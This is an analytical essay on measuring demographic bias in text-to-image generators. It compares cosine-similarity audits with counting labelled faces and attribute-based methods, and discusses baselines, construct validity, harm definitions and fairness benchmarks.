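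Ghosh and Caliskan say their result agrees with Wolfe and Caliskan's work on CLIP. But Wolfe and Caliskan measured the average cosine, not a variance, and they used real photographs, so their result reflects CLIP and not an image generator.

### The baseline from real photographs

In the real photographs Wolfe and Caliskan studied, the average similarity for Black people (0.604) fell between those for White and Indian people. The average was 0.592 for women and 0.566 for men. Age made a larger difference, with averages of 0.574 for people in their thirties, 0.623 for those over 70 and 0.692 for children under three. A generator that drew one group as older could therefore raise the similarity within that group without making the faces more alike in any other way.

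This is why an auditor needs real photographs for comparison. Suppose a generator's pictures of Indian people have an average similarity of 0.70 and its pictures of White people 0.65. With the same encoder, real photographs of the two groups average 0.626 and 0.573, as Wolfe and Caliskan found with CLIP. The generated pictures exceed these baselines by 0.074 and 0.077, so the generator has reduced the variety within both groups by about the same amount, even though the Indian pictures look more uniform.

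Face encoders also need a baseline from real faces. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial face-recognition systems on 333 volunteers. All five gave higher similarity scores to two different people if they shared a race and gender, but an iris-recognition system did not. A positive homogeneity gap is therefore normal for real faces, and an auditor has to show that the gap for generated faces is larger.

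The size of the effect also varies between groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews tests with ArcFace in which pairs of different women scored as more similar than pairs of different men, among Caucasian, African American and Asian people. At a fixed threshold, most studies find more false matches for African Americans than for Caucasians. This could account for some of the 0.110 gap for Black-classified faces in Flux Schnell, but Mucher and colleagues report no scores for real photographs, so it isn't clear how much.

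Dark skin by itself is a less likely explanation. In an experiment described in the same review, researchers compared skin tones in two sets of paired photographs of different African American men, one with unusually high similarity scores and one with ordinary scores. The skin tones in the two sets were almost the same, both with ArcFace and with an older encoder of the kind that AlDahoul and colleagues used. Very few of the men had light skin, so the experiment can't rule out an effect across the full range of skin tones. But it suggests that dark skin alone wouldn't cause a face encoder to produce a result like Imagen's 0.405.

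The real photographs should resemble the generated ones in everything except the faces. Wolfe and Caliskan's photographs aren't ID portraits, so they would be a poor baseline for Mucher and colleagues' pictures. The Chicago Face Database, a research collection of portraits of 597 people who reported their own race and gender, would be a closer match.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) plotted CLIP's embeddings of those portraits. The embeddings clustered by race and gender, but each group formed several clusters. An auditor could check how many of a group's clusters the generated pictures fall into. If all of them fell into one cluster, the generator would be showing less variety than CLIP can detect in real people from that group.

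### Uniform pictures and stereotypes

Even a well-measured excess doesn't show what the pictures have in common. Fifty portraits could be alike because every man has a beard, which might be a stereotype, or because the generator keeps drawing the same unremarkable face. A generator could also put everyone from one country in traditional dress but vary their faces, which a face embedding would mostly miss because it leaves out the clothes. An auditor still has to look at the pictures, but similarity scores can help choose which ones. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), for example, ranks the 50 pictures of "a person" by their average similarity to the other 49.

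AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether uniform pictures affect what people believe. Each participant saw six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men. In one version all six had beards, and in the other their facial hair varied. The participants described each man's age, skin tone and facial hair, then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. A separate group of 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

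People who saw only bearded men gave higher estimates than those who saw no pictures, while people who saw the varied set gave lower ones. A similar experiment with women and head coverings had the same result. Telling people that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference.

This is direct evidence that a uniform set of pictures can change people's estimates, at least for a few minutes. The effect may be weaker in ordinary use, because the participants had to describe each man's facial hair just before estimating how common beards are. The researchers also chose the pictures for a visible trait, so the experiment doesn't show that pictures with high cosine similarity but no such shared trait would have the same effect.

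## What must be added before closeness can be called a default or a harm?

An auditor who finds that the pictures of "a person" are closer to those of "a man" than to those of "a woman" usually also wants to conclude that men are the generator's default and that this harms people who aren't men. Those conclusions require four separate claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
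|---|---|
| The "person" pictures are closer to the "man" pictures | A gap that chance, uniform sets, scenery and the encoder don't explain |
| Most of the "person" pictures show men | A count of the people in them |
| The generator treats men as the standard person | The same majority across wordings and situations, and little change when the prompt says "man" |
| This harms people | Evidence from viewers, or an argument about what the pictures reinforce |

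An auditor cannot directly observe "treating men as standard" in a picture. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) discusses unobservable constructs like this, including socioeconomic status. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, using a model with its own assumptions. An auditor who interprets cosine similarity as showing a default makes such an assumption, usually without stating it.

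### Counting the people

Balestri skipped similarity scores and counted. His prompts for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He used the versions available on 28 January 2026 with their default settings, let the seeds vary and discarded nothing, which gave him 3,200 pictures. An automatic tool called DeepFace then labelled the largest face in each picture by gender, race and age. These are the shares it labelled as men:

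| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

One current generator mostly draws men for "a person" and the other almost never does, but their results for race are similar. DeepFace labelled 96.9% of GPT's people and 95.9% of Gemini's as white, and it labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

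A count is in units anyone can understand, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate because each picture is one observation. For GPT's 63.7%, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 68%. If an auditor counted 32 men in a set of 50 pictures, the interval would be wide, roughly 50% to 76%, but it would still be for the right quantity, the share of men.

What people see in the pictures can also contradict the similarity gap. Bangladesh was one of the few countries where Ghosh and Caliskan's "person" pictures scored slightly higher with "woman" than with "man". In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed people about pictures made with the same prompts and generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. A woman from Bangladesh said of the "person" set, "I'm literally not seeing any women here." A British woman said her set was mostly men, which fits the UK's gap of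 0.16. These are two people's impressions rather than a count, and the interviewers may have used different pictures from the original audit. But the Bangladeshi woman's comment is what we would expect if a gap near zero doesn't mean an even split.

### What the labels cost

Counting requires labels, which can be wrong. In *BiasIG*, a benchmark for social bias in image generators, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic labellers with ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images. CLIP labelled sex correctly in 87.2% of the images, race in 71.4% and age in only 37.9%. A different model that they fine-tuned on FairFace reached 100% for sex, 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age.

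A labeller that mislabels men and women at the same rate makes a majority look smaller. With a 13% error rate for each, a set of only men would be measured as 87% men, and a measured 63.7% would really be about 69%. Unequal errors are worse, because they can create a majority. A labeller that mislabels 20% of women and 5% of men would report 57.5% men in a balanced set. Balestri treats DeepFace's labels as consistent proxies and reports no human check of them. The extreme results are fairly safe anyway, since the same tool labelled 99.2% of one set as men and 99.5% of another as women, but GPT's 63.7% is less secure.

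The race labels also miss large differences in skin tone. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures had a skin tone of Fitzpatrick type III or darker (the scale runs from I, the lightest, to VI), compared with 6% of GPT's. Yet DeepFace labelled nearly all the people in both sets of pictures white. Balestri suspects that blush and warm make-up on Gemini's many women account for some of the difference in tone.

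For nonbinary people, better labels wouldn't help. DeepFace has only the labels "man" and "woman", so it assigns every nonbinary person one or the other, as Balestri acknowledges. Luo and colleagues leave nonbinary people out of their benchmark because nobody can reliably infer nonbinary gender from appearance. Adding a third label would mean training a classifier on some idea of what nonbinary people look like, which would probably be a stereotype.

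A similarity score still has this problem, because the auditor only writes "person of nonbinary gender" in a prompt and the generator supplies the stereotype. One nonbinary interviewee called the people in the generated pictures "women-lite", and another saw feminine faces with masculine features added on top. The researchers then measured cosine similarity, and the nonbinary pictures scored between 0.64 and 0.78 with the "woman" pictures and between 0.38 and 0.46 with the "man" pictures.

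Ghosh and Caliskan's score of 0.41 between "person" and "person of nonbinary gender" depends on both sets of pictures. If the nonbinary pictures had looked just like the "woman" pictures, they should have scored about 0.59, as the "woman" pictures did. Something else must have set them apart, perhaps hair or styling. If Stable Diffusion started drawing nonbinary people as what one interviewee called "normal people", the 0.41 would probably rise even if every "person" picture stayed the same. A low score is therefore decent evidence that the generator draws nonbinary people oddly, but poor evidence that its pictures of "a person" exclude them.

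### From a majority to a standard

In Balestri's audit, men are GPT's default for "a person" in the sense that it mostly draws men. The results for "someone" count against the stronger claim that GPT treats men as the standard human being. Most English speakers would treat "someone" and "a person" as nearly the same request, but GPT mostly draws women for "someone". Balestri suggests that "someone" has female associations of its own for this generator. If so, "a human being" may have male ones. No prompt, including these two, can show what GPT draws when the wording has no influence.

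An auditor can check whether one group dominates in very different situations. Luo and colleagues compare paired prompts such as "rich" and "poor". If a generator draws too many white people for both, they call this *ignorance*, because it falls back on one group whatever the context. If it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", they call it *discrimination*, an association between the group and wealth. Only ignorance looks like a default. On a scale from 0 (ignorance) to 100 (discrimination), all eight generators they tested scored between 62 and 66. These were older systems, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a group that dominates for one prompt also dominates for others.

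Another sign of a default is that naming the group changes the pictures little, while naming other groups changes them a lot. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for this in pictures without people. Their method, SODA, compares pictures generated from prompts such as "car" with those from "car for women" or "car for elderly people". The version revised in 2026 used 8,000 pictures, 20 for each combination of eight kinds of object, five generators (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and SDXL) and ten prompts (one neutral and nine naming a group).

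GPT-4o, a model that can describe pictures, labelled each image on eight attributes. Four were the same for every object: product colour, background colour, text on the product and text on the background. GPT-4o proposed the other four for each object after seeing sample images. For cars, these were body type, headlights, wheels and lighting. One of the researchers checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92.3% of them.

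For each attribute, they compared the neutral pictures with a group's pictures by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each value in the two sets, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no value in common. If half of the neutral cars were silver and half black, say, and every car "for men" were black, the divergence for colour would be 0.31. Averaged over attributes, objects and generators, the results were:

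| Group named in the prompt | Average divergence from neutral | Comparisons with p < 0.01, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged | 0.222 | 20 |
| White | 0.234 | 31 |
| Men | 0.266 | 28 |
| Asian | 0.269 | 27 |
| Young adults | 0.270 | 29 |
| Black | 0.284 | 35 |
| Latinx | 0.291 | 36 |
| Women | 0.295 | 32 |
| Elderly | 0.302 | 31 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral prompts produce objects most like those produced for middle-aged and White people, and that these groups are over-represented in the generators' defaults. They call the pattern remarkably robust across generators and objects, but the correlation they give as support is weak (0.37, with a spread of 0.30).

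The last column, which totals the permutation tests, supports the result for middle-aged people much better than the one for White people. Naming White people changed the objects significantly more often than naming Asian people did. Some of that change seems to come from treating "White" as the object's color, since GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image produced 20 white cars for "car for White people."

Two sets of 20 pictures from the same prompt will differ a little by chance, especially in colour. SDXL's averages were all between 0.19 and 0.25, yet only 18 of its 72 comparisons were significant, so a divergence of about 0.2 may be only noise for a generator whose pictures varied. "Middle-aged" may also add little to the prompt, since most people who buy toasters are neither very young nor very old. That would explain the low score without an implicit middle-aged customer.

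### Why colours are easier to interpret than angles

Even with these doubts, SODA's results are much easier to debate than a cosine similarity score. When the prompt asked for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups. CLIP would presumably give these a low similarity to coffee cups, and an auditor who saw only the score might attribute it to feminine styling. FLUX.2 Pro's laptops for women were all rose gold. GPT Image-1's toasters changed from silver to light pink for women, and its cars changed from sedans to SUVs for Black people. Anyone can look at the pictures and dispute the label, or accept it and argue that the difference doesn't matter.

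Because each attribute keeps its own score, an auditor can break down an average divergence of 0.30 and find that most of it comes from colour. An auditor can't break down a cosine between CLIP embeddings this way. Choi and colleagues also plotted CLIP embeddings of the cars, and for three of the generators the cars for men and for women formed separate clusters. This confirmed that the cars differed, but the researchers needed the attributes to say how.

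The drawback is that someone has to choose the attributes, and the score leaves out whatever isn't on the list. The researchers went through all 8,000 pictures themselves and found that Qwen-Image printed the faces of elderly people on cups "for elderly people", and that GPT Image-1 wrote "Latinx Time" on clocks. GPT-4o also proposed different lists for different generators, so the generators' averages aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o's own biases seem to matter less than one might fear, since the divergences correlated with the original ones at about 0.86 when two other models labelled some of the pictures.

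Named attributes don't guarantee a sensible scale, though. For neutral prompts, Luo and colleagues take the cosine between the generated and target demographic shares, rather than between embeddings, then add 1 and halve the result. If the target is half men and half women, a generator that draws only men has a cosine of 0.71 and scores 0.85 out of 1. GPT, with 63.7% men, would score 0.98. A reader who sees a score of 0.85 would probably not guess that the generator drew no women.

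### The most central picture isn't the most typical

Auditors sometimes also use similarity to find the picture that best represents a set. The user study ranked 50 "person" pictures by average similarity, with scores from 0.67 to 0.83. The top picture is the one nearest the middle of the set, as measured by an encoder. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan describe it as the one that Stable Diffusion considers closest to the prompt, but the calculation uses neither the prompt nor the generator.

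They then compared these scores with what people expected. In October and November 2023, 133 online participants each chose 20 of the 50 pictures and arranged them in a diamond of eight rows, from most to least like what they expected for "a person". The top two rows together hold three pictures, so an average picture would appear there about eight times across all participants.

- The picture that appeared there most often did so 19 times. Its average similarity was 0.73, which ranked 40th of 50.
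- The runner-up appeared 18 times and ranked 38th, also with a rounded score of 0.73.
- The picture that ranked 3rd for similarity, with 0.81, landed in the single bottom place 39 times.

The researchers see a large gap between what users expect and what the generator draws. Their most convincing evidence is that 29% of participants chose the same picture as least expected, and it was one of the most central. Participants agreed much less about the most expected picture. Only 14 of the 133 ranked the leading picture first, so its lead was small. The study gives no correlation across all 50 pictures, and the pictures ranked 38 and 40 score only about 0.1 below the highest. It is also unclear whether participants were thinking of a typical person or of what they expected an AI to draw.

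The picture with the highest average similarity to the others can be of a rare kind. In an invented example, 24 pictures have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), another 24 have (0.8, −0.6) and two have (1, 0). The first two groups might show bearded men and long-haired women, and the last two pictures might show people who look a bit like both. A picture in either large group has an average similarity of 0.64 to the others. The two in the middle have the highest average, 0.80, although the other 48 pictures look different from them. An auditor who presented one of these two as "Stable Diffusion's typical person" would be showing a kind of face that the generator rarely produces.

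The researchers also used these scores to check what interviewees told them. A woman from Venezuela had said that the women in her pictures all had the same nose. The 50 pictures had average similarities of 0.62 to 0.79, which the researchers took as confirmation. The scores are weak evidence, weaker than her own remark, because the range for plain "person" was higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, and whole-picture similarity is a poor test of whether noses match.

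### What counts as harm

Even a clear default isn't automatically a harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does from the effects of doing it. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction also applies to images. On its account, representational harm occurs when an output reinforces a harmful social hierarchy, and this happens as soon as the system produces the output. Changes in what people believe or feel can come at the same time or later.

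Auditors can mean two things by "harm", and each needs different evidence. If they mean that the pictures reinforce a hierarchy, they have to say which hierarchy and how the pictures reproduce it, but they don't have to show that a viewer was hurt. If they mean that the pictures affect what people believe or feel, they have to study people.

An auditor could easily mistake high within-group similarity and low cross-group similarity for the first kind of evidence. Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as presenting members of a group as similar to one another and different from other groups in particular characteristics, which the output also presents as signs of truly belonging to the group. Portraits of one group could produce those similarity scores because they share a grey wall, which would not meet this definition.

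For erasure, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list six things that anyone making the claim must specify. They too have language systems in mind. Applied to the claim that pictures of "a person" erase women, their list might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | Women |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The pictures from the neutral prompt |
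| Base knowledge: what the pictures should reflect | The people who exist |
| Background conditions: the pattern that shouldn't continue | A history of treating men as the normal case |
| Alternative: an output that continues it less | A set in which half the people are women |
| De-emphasis: how the output falls short of the alternative | It shows fewer women |

Cosine similarity could help only with the last row, and a count works better there. The other rows depend on history and judgement, which auditors have to supply whatever they measure.

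The user study's interviews are the second kind of evidence, which is about people. The researchers don't present any of the 14 interviewees as speaking for a country. A Canadian man of Asian descent found it "pretty sad" that nobody in his pictures looked like him. The strongest reaction came from a Venezuelan woman, whose set of images for "woman from Venezuela" included eight black squares from the safety filter. She was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the ranking task. The prompt specified both a gender and a country, so she wasn't reacting to a default. Harm can occur without a default, and an audit limited to the prompt "a person" would have missed this case.

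An experiment is needed to show whether seeing mostly men in images generated for "a person" changes anyone's beliefs. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* has a design that auditors could adapt. In one condition, the pictures were 100 headshots of "a financial manager" from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85% of them White men according to 30 observers. In the control condition, they were fractals. For a study of defaults, a balanced set of people would be a better control, because any difference would then come from the mix of people and not from seeing faces. AlDahoul and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their experiment on beards, but they asked about one named group, not people in general.

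### The case for a cheap screen

Similarity scores are still one of the best ways to decide which prompts deserve a closer look. They need no labels on the pictures, so nobody has to decide who looks like a man, and they work for groups that nobody could label by eye, such as castes. Once the pictures exist, the scores take very little computation, so comparing 136 prompts is practical. They can also reflect features of the pictures that nobody thought to list.

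The method still uses labels, however, because they are in the prompts, and the generator's training determines how it depicts them. A "man" set shows how Stable Diffusion depicts men, so an auditor who measures closeness to that set is using one of the generator's stereotypes to look for another.

A screen also has to detect the harms that matter. In a discussion of image-tagging software, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out that no type of harm has just one way to measure it. A researcher looking for stereotyping can check whether certain tags ever appear, compare how often they appear for different groups, or compare how accurate they are. An average cosine is closest to comparing how often something appears. One degrading picture in 50 would barely change the average, although that picture may be the one people complain about.

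Whether a score can support a larger claim depends on its *construct validity*, meaning whether it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow seven tests of construct validity from the social sciences. Three of them would settle most of the doubts about cosine audits.

*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other good measures of the same thing. Balestri published his pictures, and the share of men in them ranges from 0.5% to 99.2% across prompt groups, which makes them well suited to checking a similarity gap. An auditor would only need to generate "man" and "woman" sets with both generators, calculate the gap for each of the eight prompt groups and see whether it rises with the share of men. A line fitted to these results for each generator would also show which gap corresponds to an even split.

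*Discriminant validity* means the measure doesn't just reflect something other than what it is meant to measure. If converting the pictures to greyscale or replacing the background wall changes the gap as much as replacing the people does, the auditor isn't measuring a default.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts related facts outside the audit, such as what users notice or object to. Rankings by 133 participants tested this for the most central picture, and the picture ranked 3rd did badly on the test.

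A gap that passes these tests can reasonably be used in place of a count for similar prompts, with the same generator and encoder. Wallach and colleagues stress that validity in one context doesn't carry over to another, so the gap needs to be tested again for a new generator. Even a gap that passes wouldn't be evidence of harm, which is a different concept and needs its own tests.

They also ask what happens when people act on a measure. When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas, the differences between groups fell by 31% on average. FLUX.2 Pro's pictures also became slightly more varied, but GPT Image-1's and Qwen-Image's became more uniform, as if each model had replaced its stereotypes with one safe design. The changes in variety were not statistically significant overall. A company that only tried to shrink its similarity gaps could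 likewise end up with more uniform pictures of people.

### Compared with what?

Describing GPT Image 1.5 as mostly drawing men for "a person" requires no benchmark, but saying that it draws too many men does. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviewed the research on bias in image generators and found that most studies that set a target don't justify it. The usual targets are parity, meaning equal shares for every group, and proportional representation, meaning shares that match some real population.

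For gender, parity and population share nearly coincide, because about half of all people are women. For race, GPT's figure of 96.9% white fails any worldwide benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters most for small groups and for countries. Parity among the 27 countries in Ghosh and Caliskan's audit would give Papua New Guinea 3.7% of the pictures, while its share of the world's population is about 0.1%. By the population benchmark, the low similarity between "a person" and "a person from Papua New Guinea" is hardly surprising, but India's low score is much harder to excuse, because about a sixth of the world's people live there.

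An auditor also has to decide which population to use as a benchmark. Mucher and colleagues used the US census, which suits prompts with American surnames and places better than the prompt "a person". Luo and colleagues generally use world figures, but use US labour statistics for occupations. They call these practical proxies, not universal targets for fairness.

Some interviewees instead wanted their group to appear in at least a few images. A man from an Indian city accepted that most pictures of "a person from India" would show rural people, since most Indians are rural, but he had hoped to see himself in one or two of the 50. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh said of her community, "We're small but we're there." *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) similarly argues that researchers measuring the erasure of an underrepresented group in language systems should set majorities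 aside and ask whether the group is covered at all.

Testing coverage requires many images. If a group makes up 2% of a country and a generator matches that rate exactly, a set of 50 pictures will contain nobody from the group 36% of the time. An auditor would need about 150 pictures before the group's absence became good evidence of erasure.

User expectation is the weakest of these benchmarks. It is useful for judging whether a product will disappoint people, but expectations can contain the bias the auditor is looking for. If everyone expected a person to be a man, a generator that drew only men would pass.

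An auditor also needs to say how far from the target is too far, whatever the target is. Smith and colleagues distinguish studies that only measure the distance to a target from those that also set a tolerance, and they argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness should set one. Suppose the target is half men, with a tolerance of five percentage points either way. GPT's result for "a person" fails, because its whole interval, 59% to 68%, lies above 55%. With only 50 pictures, the interval would extend below 55%, and the auditor would have to generate more pictures before deciding.
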